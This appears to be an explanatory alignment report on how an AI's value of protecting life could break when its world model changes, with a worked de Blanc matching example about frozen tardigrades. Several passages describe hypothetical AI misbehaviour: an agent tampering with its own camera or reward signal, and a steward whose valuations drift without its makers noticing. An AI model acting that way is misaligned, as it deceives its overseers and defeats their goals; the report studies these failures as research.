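# What happens to an AI's concept of life when its world model changes

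## How a change of world model can unsettle a value

An agent, meaning any person or machine that acts to reach a goal, faces an ontological crisis when its goal refers to things that its model of the world no longer contains or no longer defines clearly. For example, an AI might begin by describing a forest as trees, deer and mushrooms and end by describing it as molecules, flows of energy or patterns of information. If its makers gave it a goal about deer, that goal may have no meaning in the later description. Something similar happens to a believer who loses faith in God and, with it, the terms in which many old plans made sense. The value at issue here is the protection of living things, which is a natural goal to give a powerful machine but a hard one to keep stable while the machine learns.

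### World models and utility functions

A world model, or ontology, is the set of kinds of things and states that an agent uses to describe and predict the world. Researchers use the term loosely, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines it broadly as a learned representation that captures enough of an environment's structure, state or dynamics to support understanding, prediction or decisions. Such a model leaves most things out. A weather model, for example, keeps only the properties of the atmosphere that matter to a forecast. Two good models of the same place can therefore have few terms in common, as a forester's and a chemist's do.

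An agent with long-range goals needs a world model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved this in *General agents contain world models* for agents that can carry out any chain of up to *n* sub-goals with at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance of success. Their method gives the agent goals it can meet in either of two ways, and its choice shows which way is likelier to succeed. From enough such choices, an observer can estimate the probability *P* that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most √(2*P*(1−*P*) / ((*n*−1)(1−δ))). If *P* is 0.5 and the agent is flawless (δ = 0), chains of 51 sub-goals give *P* to within 0.1, and chains of 201 to within 0.05.

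The proof covers finite environments that the agent sees in full, and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that see only part of their environment. The result doesn't apply to agents that plan only one step ahead, but a guardian of wildlife has to plan for years. It will therefore have a world model, which will have to become more accurate as the guardian takes on longer plans. But the proof assumes that the list of possible states is given, so it doesn't guarantee that an agent will keep describing the world in its makers' terms.

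A utility function gives each possible state of the world a number for how good the agent considers it. If the function gives one point per deer, a state with forty deer scores 40. The function works only when the description of a state includes the number of deer, so it can't score a state described only by the positions of molecules.

### When the terms go missing

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes how a change of model can leave an agent unable to apply its utility function. Programmers define the function over the states of a model they understand. They let the agent upgrade or replace that model as it learns, because an agent that could never change its model would be weak. After a change, the utility function still refers to the old model, so the agent cannot rank its options until it has a translation, a rule for applying values stated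 in the old model to the states of the new one.

De Blanc's example is an agent that models the world with classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. In its model, the movement of atoms determines temperature, so its utility function is ultimately a function of moving atoms. When quantum physics replaces the classical model, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the new model may not include them at all. Physicists have a quantum account of temperature, so a good translation exists in this case, but the utility function doesn't contain it and someone has to supply it. De Blanc proposed a way to match the states of two models automatically, but called it ad hoc and too slow for large models.

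Even a goal much more precise than "keep it warm" can stop working as intended when an agent's world model changes. *Ontology identification*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, considers an agent that is meant to make as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. Suppose its programmers know about atoms but not nuclei, and its model treats a carbon atom as a basic object without parts. The agent then finds evidence for protons and neutrons. The sensible response is to redefine carbon as any atom with six protons in its nucleus and keep making diamond. But if the agent can only consider worlds made of basic atoms, its best explanation of the evidence is that a giant computer made of such atoms is simulating nuclear physics and feeding the results to its camera. The agent then tries to increase the amount of diamond in the imagined world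 outside the simulation and gives no value to the diamonds in front of it.

The essay offers no formula that would yield the common-sense result, and calls finding one an open problem. The same question arises, probably much earlier, when an agent finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds, even without a revolution in physics.

One way to avoid this problem is to define the goal over sensory input alone. A camera delivers the same kind of signal whichever theory of physics the agent holds, so a utility function over signals stays defined when the theory changes. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, works this way, maximising the numbers that arrive on a reward channel. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because the builders of an agent want changes in the world outside it. The signal only stands in for those changes, and an agent that values the signal has a reason to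 tamper with its source. An agent asked for pictures of diamonds could seize its own webcam and show it pictures of diamonds, and one built to protect wildlife could show its camera old footage of herons.

### Why life is a hard instance

Chemists accept a definition of diamond, but no single definition of life has won universal acceptance, according to *What Lives?* (Bender, Kofman and colleagues, 2025), which collected answers from 68 experts. An appendix to *On the Liveliness of Artificial Life* (2023) lists 135 candidates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Life* gives a counterexample for each familiar criterion: fire also processes energy, geological formations are also organised, and parasites are alive but do not sustain themselves. NASA's working definition, "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution", arguably excludes mules, which cannot breed.

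People can use the concept of life because they learn it from examples. In *Preschoolers' anthropomorphizing of robots*, 93% of the five-year-olds said that an animal is alive and 84% said that artifacts are not. The same children did no better than chance when asked whether two robots were alive. *Between living and nonliving* concludes that children piece together the distinction from experience, without a consistent theory. A concept learned this way works well for things that resemble the examples, and the robots did not resemble them enough.

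The concept of life is easy to learn but hard to extend because its usual features (cells, metabolism, growth, reproduction, evolution) nearly always occur together. If each feature is either present or absent, there are 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Almost every example a learner meets has all five features, like a deer, or none, like a stone. These examples don't determine which of the other 30 combinations count as alive. There are 2³⁰ (about a billion) ways to label those combinations, and all of them fit the examples equally well.

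Most of these labellings are absurd, and a sensible learner would ignore them. But even the simple rules conflict. "Alive if it has cells", "alive if it metabolises" and "alive if it has at least three of the five" all classify deer as alive and stones as not alive. They give different results for borderline cases, which have some features of typical living things but lack others. A new world model can reveal such cases to an agent and show it how to create them.

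In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2025) doubts that more examples would settle the matter, and argues from values that AI developers already try to instil. Suppose that a system learns to value transparency at a time when this means giving clear explanations. Later it becomes able to give clear explanations that do not reflect how it reached its answer. "Transparency" now has two meanings, clarity and faithfulness, and the old training data does not distinguish them because the people who produced it had not drawn the distinction. New data in the old vocabulary has the same defect. The argument seems right about data in the old vocabulary, but people who have noticed the distinction can label new examples with it in mind, provided that they notice it before the agent acts on it and agree on how to label the examples.

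### The steward

The cases that follow all use the steward, an imagined AI whose makers told it to keep as much life as possible in a nature reserve. It learned "living" from labelled examples, with animals, plants, fungi and bacteria as living and stones, water and machines as not living. Its utility is the amount of life in the reserve. (Whether "amount" means a headcount or a total weight can stay open until a case depends on it.) The steward is competent and has no wish to cheat. The old model is the world model in which the steward learned this value, and the new model is whatever replaces it.

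Each time the model changes, three questions apply: where the old boundary between living and non-living falls in the new model, which translations of the value are available, and what the steward would do if it controlled the reserve's fences, pumps and budget. The last question keeps the inquiry from becoming a dispute about words, because a change in classification does no harm unless it alters a decision.

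Some people want machines with a value of this kind. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel (2025) that developers should aim for an AI "robustly aligned to care about sentient life". Sentient life, meaning creatures that can feel, is a narrower class than life, but where its boundary is drawn matters just as much. Patel replied that most sentient beings will eventually be AIs, so humans would make up a very small fraction of what such a system cares for.

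In a 2026 LessWrong post, Davey Morse proposed building a "life detector" for AI agents, software that could examine an image, a sound recording or a text and pick out where there is life in it. The argument for it is that a robot sent to protect the flowers in a field has to know where they are, while one sent to destroy them can flatten everything without knowing what a flower is. One commenter objected that people have always honoured and protected things they only imagine or infer. That objection has some force for honouring, but less for the steward's kind of protection, which requires deciding where to put a fence.

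Morse then needed a criterion for life. A test based on carbon would include coal and rubbish. One based on DNA would include dead leaves but exclude cathedrals, and one based on self-reflection would exclude dogs and infants. The proposed criterion is "accumulated care", which means there is life wherever care has built up, whether a thing's care for itself or others' care for it. An organism has a great deal of it. A painting has plenty too, since every brushstroke is a trace of somebody's effort, and even a pavement has a little if people have carved it or worn it smooth.

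Morse's complaint that DNA misses cathedrals shows that Morse wants to capture what people cherish rather than what biologists study. The detector would measure that and call it life. If the steward used it, the translation would agree fairly well with the old labels on deer and stones, but it would also count artworks as alive. A painting may score lower than a tree, but because both are on the same scale, enough paintings would outweigh the tree. If paintings cost less to keep than woodland, then by this measure the steward should clear woodland to make room for them.

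### Where the boundary can end up

A 2016 University of Tartu thesis, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, argues that researchers have treated a family of problems as one, although each has its own difficulty and remedies. For the concept of life, it helps to separate three outcomes: the boundary moves, the boundary disappears, or the agent is left with a choice.

A boundary moves when the new model still has a clear line but in a different place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts the philosopher Carol Cleland's example of the alchemists, who recognized several "waters", among them *aqua fortis*, or strong water. Atomic theory showed that ordinary water is H₂O and *aqua fortis* is nitric acid, so *aqua fortis* no longer counted as a kind of water. A good theory of life's origins could move the boundary of life in a similar way. The steward would then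 know what to do, but its total could jump or collapse overnight even though nothing in the reserve had changed, and its spending would follow the total.

In other cases, nothing in the new model corresponds to the line the old one drew. Tegmark (2014), in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, imagines an AI with the goal of getting as many human souls as possible into heaven, which then learns that there are no souls. The steward would be in the same position if its new model contained only molecules and reactions, with no grouping that matched "organism". Its utility function might then assign every state the same number, so it would have no reason to do anything and the pumps would stop. Or, like the diamond-maker, it might act for the sake of some improbable world in which the old model is still true.

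In the remaining outcome, the new model offers several clear places to draw the line, and the old value does not favour any of them. A diamond-making AI that has learned about neutrons must decide whether carbon-14, which bonds like ordinary carbon but is heavier, counts as carbon. *Ontology identification* compares this with the question of how much to care about chimpanzees, which have many of the parts of a human mind but lack others. Rewriting "person" in terms of those parts also settles whether a chimpanzee counts as one, even if nobody intended that.

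Physicians faced such a choice about death once machines could keep a body going after the brain had failed. They decided that irreversibility was what mattered for their purposes and adopted whole-brain death as the criterion, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the facts had not changed. Physicians could argue the question out within their profession. The steward could refer its question to its makers, which is the obvious remedy and probably the best one. But *Ontology identification* raises a problem with this remedy. If the steward identifies its makers by a description in the old model, it must translate "maker" into the new model before it can ask them what "living" should mean.

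## What language models have learned about the word "life"

The steward's makers might build it on a large language model, a network trained to predict text. The training text would use the word "life" in cell biology, physics, theology and obituaries, so the steward's world model might hold several concepts of life before it changes. Some researchers have used language models to compare people's definitions of life. Others have looked inside the networks for a distinction between living and non-living things.

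### Sixty-eight answers to one question

For *What Lives?* (*Biological Theory*, 2026), Bender and colleagues emailed researchers in biology, physics, computer science and engineering and asked each to define life in about three sentences. The 68 answers have little in common. Andy Adamatzky's entire answer was "Reproduction. with mutations." Richard Watson called life the pattern and process of love. Nick Lane thought a formal definition was unhelpful because living is a process and any line drawn across a continuum is arbitrary.

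The team gave pairs of definitions to three language models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, which newer models have since overtaken. Each model scored every pair from −1 (incompatible) to 1 (fully aligned), three times in each order, and the team averaged the 18 scores. It converted the average *r* into a distance, √(2(1−*r*)), which is 0 for full agreement, about 1.41 for unrelated definitions and 2 for opposition. An algorithm then merged the closest definitions into groups and the groups into larger groups. The team stopped it before it merged clearly different ideas, which left eight groups. Claude wrote a title and a consensus definition for each group, with instructions to keep only ideas that more than half of the group's definitions shared.

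| Group | Members | Consensus definition, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Autonomy | 24 | A goal-directed system that maintains itself, processes information and adapts |
| Dissipative Self-Organizing Systems | 21 | A process that uses a flow of energy to organise and maintain itself within a semi-permeable boundary |
| Self-Replicating Thermodynamic Systems | 8 | A physical and chemical system that stays organised and reproduces itself |
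| Self-Sustaining Dynamic Patterns | 4 | A lasting pattern that recreates the conditions for its own existence and expresses consciousness |
| Pragmatic Definitional Skepticism | 4 | Whatever a particular research purpose requires |
| Informational Self-Replication | 3 | Information in a physical carrier that copies itself and resists decay |
| Perceptual Categorization | 2 | A category that observers impose on the world |
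| Dynamic Relational Process | 2 | Movement and exchange with the surroundings, received from earlier life and passed on |

The two largest groups contain 45 of the 68 definitions, and Bender and colleagues see a consensus emerging there. But the two groups would lead the steward to treat a mule differently. A mule is alive under Cognitive Autonomy because it maintains itself and pursues goals. It can't reproduce, so under a strict reading of Self-Replicating Thermodynamic Systems, the steward would stop counting it as alive and budgeting for its hay.

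Some individual answers would have stranger effects. Timothy Jackson regards tools and machines as parts of the living lineage that makes them, a view close to the physicist Sara Walker's. By that definition, the reserve's pumps and fences are part of life, and so is the steward. Chris Fields gave a circular definition, in which a thing is alive if others that see themselves as alive also see it as alive. If the steward came to consider itself alive, its own opinion would then help determine what it had to protect.

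### How far the grouping depends on the model

The eight groups come from averaged scores. In their supplementary files, Bender and colleagues also list the groups that each model's scores produced alone, which differ a good deal. Claude's scores produced seven groups, the largest with 25 people. Llama's produced ten, the largest with 32. (The preprint's table gives eleven for Llama, but the ten in the supplementary file already account for all 68 respondents.) GPT-4o's produced eleven, none larger than 16.

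The groups are numbered arbitrarily. Group 1 is "Relational Self-Sustaining Patterns" in the Claude file, "Self-Replicating Systems" in the Llama file and "Informational Emergence" in the GPT-4o file, and no one is in all three. Following the same people from file to file is more informative. Fields and Donald Hoffman, who both hold that observers create the distinction between living and non-living, form a group of two in every file. Adamatzky, Chris Adami and Rita Pizzi form their own group in the Llama file, share a group with a fourth person in the Claude file, and are in three separate groups in the GPT-4o file. Lane is in "Definitional Pragmatism" in the Claude file, "Non-Ergodic Evolution" in the Llama file and "Far-From-Equilibrium Systems" in the GPT-4o file. None of these three placements is a mistake, since Lane's answer begins with doubts about definitions and goes on to the chemistry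 of hydrothermal vents.

Sixty-eight people make 2,278 pairs. Any two of the models' groupings agree on 71% to 76% of them, meaning that both put the pair together or both keep it apart. Much of this agreement would be expected by chance, because most pairs are apart in any grouping. Groups of the same sizes filled at random would agree on about 63% to 70% of pairs. Of the 979 pairs that at least one model puts together, only 87 are together in all three groupings.

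The three models agreed much more closely on the underlying scores for how similar two definitions are, with correlations between models of 0.73 to 0.81. They differed more once the algorithm sorted the definitions into groups. Some of the instability must come from the algorithm, because a small change in a score can move a definition into another group. Newer models might agree more closely, but any agent that has to turn degrees of similarity into a yes or a no, as the steward does when it places a fence, would still face this difficulty.

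The summaries also change the definitions. One of the GPT-4o groups contains only Adamatzky's three-word definition, but its consensus definition describes a biological process that passes "genetic material" to offspring. Adamatzky mentioned neither biology nor genes, and the original definition would cover a computer program that copies itself with errors. A steward that worked from the summary would leave such a program unprotected.

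### Whether the definitions form a continuum

Bender and colleagues conclude that the definitions form a continuous landscape, and that life is better understood this way than as an either-or category. They plotted the definitions on a two-dimensional map using a method that keeps similar ones close together. They interpreted one axis as running from observer-dependent definitions to objective ones, and the other as running from processes to things. Philip Ball, a science writer and one of the respondents, wrote in The New World that the coordinates have no obvious interpretation.

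Even if the map is right that definitions of life form a continuum, it doesn't follow that things are alive to different degrees. Teachers' explanations of "triangle" might also shade into one another without any figure being half a triangle. The hand count in the same study is better evidence, though only of opinion. It found that 54% of the definitions treat being alive as a matter of degree. Daniel McShea's, for example, rates earthworms as probably very alive, viruses much less so, hurricanes only a little and rocks negligibly. With a graded concept, the steward wouldn't have to classify each thing as alive or not, but it would still need to know how much weight to give a hurricane relative to an earthworm, and McShea's answer gives no numbers.

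Bender and colleagues chose the respondents by hand and say the group doesn't represent any field, so the 54% isn't a poll of biologists either. Two of the four authors, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Michael Levin, are among the 68, although they wrote their definitions before seeing anyone else's. The models compared texts, so their scores can't show whether any definition sorts actual organisms well.

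In July 2026, Kofman, Adami and colleagues published an email exchange among 32 of the respondents in *Defining Life*, and reported that experts still disagree about how to define life and whether a definition is possible or useful. If the steward asked its makers what "living" should mean, and they asked the experts, they would get several answers.

### What a network stores about living things

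A network can summarise every definition of life yet sort things by some other rule when it makes its own predictions. The steward's value would depend on this internal sorting in its world model.

Language models represent a word as a long list of numbers, or a point in a space of many dimensions. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, explain how the points for organisms come to be arranged like a family tree. They start by measuring how much more often two words appear near each other than chance would predict, with 0 meaning no more often. This excess shrinks by about 71% with each step between the words in a tree of concepts. "Bird" and "fish" are two steps apart, through "animal", and their fitted value is 0.17. "Bird" and "flower" are four steps apart, through "animal", "organism" and "plant", and their fitted value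 is 0.014.

Nava and Wyart proved that when closeness falls off with distance in this way, the largest differences between the points follow the broadest branches of the tree. They then found this pattern in word2vec, an older and much simpler method, and in Google's small model Gemma 2B. One main direction separates animals from plants, and the next ones separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. The statistics of word pairs are enough to produce this pattern, without any special machinery for biology.

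The tree contains only organisms, so the result covers divisions within life but not the boundary between living and nonliving things. If the same mechanism works there, where the boundary falls depends on how people write. If people began to describe robots in the sentences they now use for animals, a network trained on the new text would probably place robots nearer to animals. For the steward, that would be a reclassification, because robots themselves would not have changed.

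Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, looked for the parts of a network that handle animacy, the linguist's term for whether something is alive, sentient or able to act on purpose. They used pairs of unfinished sentences such as "The bridge was inspected by the", which should continue with a person, such as an engineer, and "The bridge was flooded by the", which should continue with a thing, such as a storm. Four models (GPT-2, Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3) favoured the right kind of noun in both sentences for 45% to 50% of 9,532 pairs, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

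For the pairs that a model got right, the researchers ran the "flooded" type of sentence through the network but replaced the signals on selected connections with those from the "inspected" type. If the model's preference shifts from things to people, those connections carry the distinction. In Qwen 3, 1.74% of the connections were enough to produce at least 85% of the shift, while in the other models it took 7% to 13%. Cutting only the 20 most important connections removed more than 90% of the effect.

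These circuits mostly kept working when the researchers changed either the sentences or the nouns, though Qwen's did badly on new sentences. When both changed, the circuits chose correctly in only 5% (GPT-2) to 52% (Qwen 3) of cases. The complete networks still chose correctly in 84% to 94% of cases, so they relied on other parts to make the distinction. A developer who hopes to find the steward's "living" signal and attach a value to it may therefore find one that works only on sentences like those that revealed it. The experiment also didn't test words like "deer" or "oak". All its animate nouns referred to people, so it compared human agents with inanimate causes.

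A network can also group things much as people do without capturing how people structure those groups internally. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) compared human categories for 1,049 items with the clusters that language models form. The boundaries matched fairly well, and even old word-embedding methods came close to the best modern models. The models did worse on the internal structure of categories, such as which members people find most typical. The steward needs that structure more than the boundaries, since borderline cases are by definition untypical.

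### Whether another network has the same concept

The steward's new model might come from further training or from a different network. The steward's value would carry over more easily if networks tend to arrange concepts the same way. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds that their arrangements become more similar as networks become more capable.

Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, tested part of this on 23 language models from six families. They put about a thousand words into sentences that stressed, for example, a word's category or the feelings it evokes, and recorded how far and in which direction each word's point moved. They then predicted how a word would move in one model from how other words moved in that model, giving most weight to the words that had moved most like it in a different model. The predictions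 were clearly better than chance. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, also tended to be more similar to the most capable model in the set (a correlation of 0.78). The correlation between this similarity and model size was only 0.31 and not statistically significant.

This suggests that the steward could translate "living" by locating it in the new network through its relations to words that both networks share. But some of the similarity between networks doesn't come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that untrained networks scored 0.864 for similarity with each other, on a scale from 0 to 1, while trained networks scored 0.612. Networks of the same design are already similar before training, and training makes them less alike. The link that Hu and colleagues found with test scores does suggest that learning contributes to the similarity,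 though better training data could explain both.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) compared language models with image and video models, correcting for chance similarity. It found little evidence that the overall arrangement of concepts converges as models grow, but items did keep the same near neighbours. Near neighbours are enough to extend "living" from deer to elk, but not to classify a case that lies between living things and machines, because a new network could preserve all of that case's neighbours and still leave the boundary undecided. A theorem about natural latents gives conditions under which a concept must carry over, but none of these studies checked whether "living" meets them.

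None of these studies changed a model's description of life and then measured its preferences. Such an experiment would need a preference that can be measured, such as how the model divides a budget among the inhabitants of a simulated reserve. The researchers would train the model further on texts that describe the same inhabitants as chemistry or as information, then ask it to divide the budget again. They would also train a second copy on the same amount of unrelated text, to check whether any further training would have changed the division.

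## Frozen organisms and the method of matching two models

A tardigrade is a microscopic animal with eight legs that lives in water, moss and soil. When its surroundings dry out, it pulls in its head and legs and contracts into a motionless object that biologists call a tun. *At the Edge of Survival* (Kamilari, Pust and colleagues, 2026) reports that a tun suspends its metabolism and can keep its structure for decades. The general name for this condition is cryptobiosis. In fresh water, the tun swells, puts out its legs and becomes active again. A tun is a difficult case for the steward, which learned "living" from animals that move and eat.

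Naturalists too had trouble with animals that revived after drying. *Introduction to Bacterial Anhydrobiosis* recounts how Leeuwenhoek dried rotifers from a roof, wetted them, and reported in a letter of 1702 that they had revived. Lazzaro Spallanzani at first denied that this could happen, and John Needham, who had also studied it, publicly rejected his own findings, largely under Spallanzani's influence. In 1766, Spallanzani himself revived rotifers that had been dry for four years.

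### Suspended life

The oldest animals revived so far are roundworms found in a rodent's burrow about 40 metres below the surface in the Siberian permafrost. Shatilovich, Gade and colleagues (2023) date them to about 46,000 years ago in *A novel nematode species from the Siberian permafrost shares adaptive mechanisms*. That date comes from plant material in the burrow, so it applies to the worms only if they froze when the plants did and the ground never thawed afterwards. Once revived, the worms bred in the laboratory for more than 100 generations.

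The steward could also put animals into this state on purpose. Freezing at −80 °C kills the larvae of a common laboratory roundworm at once, but Shatilovich and colleagues found that larvae dried beforehand showed no significant loss of viability after 480 days in the freezer. These larvae then produced about as many young as larvae that had never been frozen.

Stillness alone doesn't show whether an animal is suspended or dead, so researchers add water and wait. Roszkowska, Gołdyn and colleagues (2023), in *How long can tardigrades survive in the anhydrobiotic state?*, kept tardigrades dry for up to 240 days, rehydrated them, and counted any that didn't move within 24 hours as dead. They also found that animals kept dry for longer took longer to recover, so a 24-hour limit could in principle lead researchers to count a slow one as dead. "Suspended" therefore describes what an animal would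 do if someone acted on it, and a model that records only what animals are doing cannot represent that.

Checking for metabolism would not settle every case either. *Moss survival through in situ cryptobiosis after six centuries of glacier burial* distinguishes cryptobiosis, in which metabolism stops, from dormancy, in which it continues at a low but measurable level. Dried bacteria seem to be dormant by this definition, since *Let's Dry up and Survive Together* reports that they appear to maintain detectable metabolism. *Dry versus wet dormancy* describes the core of a *Bacillus* spore as containing so little water that it behaves like a glass, in which molecules barely move and reactions nearly stop. Yet spores can germinate in about an hour after thousands of years, and Gupta, Caldbeck and colleagues (2025) found in *Early activation of bioenergetic metabolism powers bacterial spore germination*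 that their energy metabolism starts at the very beginning of germination.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that people keep their values through upheavals in physics because they do not define those values at the level of physics. A steward that values animals, rather than arrangements of molecules, could likewise revise its model of chemistry and still value deer. But suspended life is a discovery about animals themselves. It adds a third state besides alive and dead, and the steward needs to assign a value to it. Until it does, it may keep using its old rule, count the frozen burrow as empty ground and let somebody build on it.

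### How the matching works

De Blanc's method for automatically matching the states of two models would supply such a number. It applies to finite-state models, in which the world is always in one of a fixed list of states. The agent chooses an action, the world moves to a new state with some probability, and the agent gets an observation that depends on the new state but doesn't see the state itself. A table *T* for each action gives the probability of moving from any state to any other, and a table *A* gives the probability of each observation in each state.

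The translation is a map φ from new states to old ones. It may be probabilistic, so that a new state might count as 70% one old state and 30% another. The new state's value is then the weighted average of the two old values. If the old states are worth 1 and 0, the new state is worth 0.7.

To find a good φ, the method also looks for a map back from old states to new ones. De Blanc writes it φ⁻¹, although it need not exactly undo φ. To test the maps, the method translates a state in the new model into the old model with φ, uses the old model to predict the effect of an action, and translates the prediction back with φ⁻¹. The result should be close to the new model's direct prediction. The method repeats this test in the other direction, and uses two more tests to check whether translated states lead to the right observations.

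De Blanc measures closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a true set of probabilities *P* and an approximation *Q*, this is the sum over all outcomes of *P* ln(*P*/*Q*). When the true outcome is certain, the divergence reduces to −ln of the probability of that outcome under *Q*. It is 0 if that probability is 1, about 0.69 if it is one half, and infinite if it is 0, so the worst possible approximation is one that rules out something that really happens.

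With *D* for the divergence, summed over all the starting states in a table, and the subscripts 0 and 1 for the old and new models, the method chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to minimise

Σ [*D*(*T*₁ ‖ φ⁻¹*T*₀φ) + *D*(*T*₀ ‖ φ*T*₁φ⁻¹)] + *D*(*A*₁ ‖ *A*₀φ) + *D*(*A*₀ ‖ *A*₁φ⁻¹)

where the sum Σ runs over the actions. (The displayed formula in de Blanc's paper has an extra map in each of the last two terms, which must be a misprint, because the tables would then have the wrong sizes to multiply. The paper's own explanation gives the version above.)

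### The corridor with an extra cell

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells.

De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them in small steps. Its runs ended at several different solutions. The best of ten runs matched the two leftmost cells of the new corridor to the two leftmost cells of the old one, and likewise for the two rightmost. It split the new middle cell almost evenly between the old second and third cells (0.503 and 0.496). The right end keeps its value of 1 and every other cell gets 0, so the agent walks to the right end, which is the desired behavior.

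De Blanc remarks that going from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the starting point. This is true of the old cells, which return as themselves at least 85% of the time, but less so of the new middle cell, which does so only about 28% of the time. The loss does no harm here because the goal is at the end of the corridor, where the agent can tell its position with certainty from its sensors. If the goal had been the old second cell, the middle cell would have had a value of 0.503 because of the corridor's geometry, not because of anything the programmers wanted.

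### The price of a frozen animal

Suspended life resembles that second corridor because the new state lies between the one the steward values and the one it doesn't. The following example was invented for this report, not taken from de Blanc, and is small enough to work out by hand.

The old model has two states for an animal, alive and dead. A living animal moves and a dead one does not. The steward has two actions, wait and warm, and in the old model neither changes the animal's state. The new model adds a third state, "suspended". A suspended animal does not move. It stays suspended if the steward waits and becomes alive if the steward warms it. Living and dead animals behave as before.

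Let φ map the new model's states to the old model's. It sends "alive" to "alive" and "dead" to "dead", and it sends a share *p* of "suspended" to "alive" and the rest to "dead". The reverse map sends old "alive" only to "alive", and it sends a share *q* of old "dead" to "suspended" and the rest to "dead". Since a live animal has value 1 and a dead one has value 0, a suspended animal has value *p*.

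Every true outcome in this example is certain, so each penalty is −ln of the probability that the translated model gives to it. Seven predictions can go wrong:

| Starting state | Action or observation | True outcome | Probability after translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New "suspended" | look | still | 1−*p* |
| New "suspended" | wait | suspended | (1−*p*)*q* |
| New "suspended" | warm | alive | *p* |
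| New "dead" | wait | dead | 1−*q* |
| New "dead" | warm | dead | 1−*q* |
| Old "dead" | wait | dead | 1−*pq* |
| Old "dead" | warm | dead | 1−*q* |

In the second row, for example, the steward predicts what waiting does to a suspended animal by translating it into the old model, where it is dead with probability 1−*p*. It stays dead, and the map back turns "dead" into "suspended" with probability *q*. The "alive" case adds nothing because the map back never turns "alive" into "suspended". In the last row, old "dead" becomes "suspended" with probability *q*, and warming then brings the animal to life, which is impossible in the old model. The prediction is therefore correct only with probability 1−*q*.

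Adding the seven penalties gives a total mismatch of

−2ln(1−*p*) − ln *p* − ln *q* − 3ln(1−*q*) − ln(1−*pq*)

which is smallest near *p* = 0.32 and *q* = 0.23. A frozen animal is thus worth about a third of a live one.

The best *p* is close to 1/3 because only one of the first three rows, warming, favours "alive", while looking and waiting favour "dead". It would be exactly 1/3 without the small term −ln(1−*pq*), which lowers it slightly. It can't be 0, because a translation that made revival impossible would incur an infinite penalty, and it can't be 1 for the same reason.

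A value of this kind has some merit. It falls between the two old values without anyone having to stipulate that it should, and it changes with the animal's chance of revival. If warming revived only half of the suspended animals and killed the rest, *p* would drop to about 0.16.

### A second heater

Now give the steward a second heater with its own switch. It revives suspended animals just as the first one does, so the steward has three actions where it had two. The table gains another copy of each of its three "warm" rows, which adds −ln *p* − 2ln(1−*q*) to the mismatch:

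−2ln(1−*p*) − 2ln *p* − ln *q* − 5ln(1−*q*) − ln(1−*pq*)

The minimum moves to about *p* = 0.49 and *q* = 0.16. "Alive" now has two of the four votes, and a frozen animal counts as half of a live one, up from a third. The animal itself has not changed, since one heater was already enough to revive it.

The effect also works in reverse. If the steward has one heater and a camera, and taking a photograph counts as an action, *p* falls to about 0.22, because photographing a frozen animal leaves it frozen and so counts in favor of "dead". With ten heaters and no camera, *p* is about 0.83.

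These differences would change what the steward does. Suppose it adds up its animals' scores, and an active tardigrade costs a dollar a year to keep while a frozen one costs 40 cents. A hundred dollars would then keep 100 active tardigrades or 250 frozen ones for a year. The frozen ones score a total of 79 with one heater and 122 with two, so the steward would keep its tardigrades active in the first case and freeze them in the second. Its makers might not notice anything wrong, because it would keep looking after the deer as before.

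De Blanc's method takes the list of actions as fixed, and de Blanc leaves open what to do when an agent's sensors or motors change. Strictly, then, this example compares two stewards that differ only in their equipment. The result is still troubling, because two stewards with the same training and the same beliefs about tardigrades would run their reserves in opposite ways.

The 0.49 figure also depends on the assumption that old "alive" goes back only to new "alive". If the method may send part of it back to "suspended", the result with one heater stays at 0.32, but with two heaters a better solution appears at *p* ≈ 0.76. Its mismatch is 5.16, compared with 5.56 for the solution at 0.49. A program that improves its maps by small steps can stop at either solution. The value of a frozen animal would then depend on the program's random starting numbers as well as the number of heaters.

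One possible repair is to average the penalties over the actions instead of adding them, but *p* still rises from about 0.24 to about 0.33 when the second heater is introduced. Another is to count identical actions only once. This would handle the second heater as described, but a heater that failed one time in a thousand would no longer be identical to the first, and *p* would jump again.

A deeper problem than the arithmetic is that φ does not depend on the value it is supposed to translate. De Blanc requires φ to depend only on the structure of the two models and not on the labels of their states, which is reasonable for an automatic method. But a collector of dead specimens would then use the same φ as the steward, and a frozen tardigrade would be worth 0.68 to the collector only because it is worth 0.32 to the steward. Whether a frozen animal should count as alive surely depends on why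 live ones matter. If they matter because they feel or act, a frozen one does not yet have what matters, but if they matter as members of a lineage that can continue, it has nearly all of it, as the worms from the burrow showed. People who agree entirely about deer can disagree about this, which makes it a mild case of splintering.

A steward that plans ahead may not need a separate value for suspension. If it counts the life in the reserve year by year, it already has a reason to keep a frozen worm it intends to revive, because the worm and its descendants will add years of life. Giving the worm a third of a point while it is frozen adds a reason to leave it in the freezer. The value of *p* matters most for animals that nobody will revive, and the case for a third of a point seems weakest for them.

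### Could the agent keep its old model?

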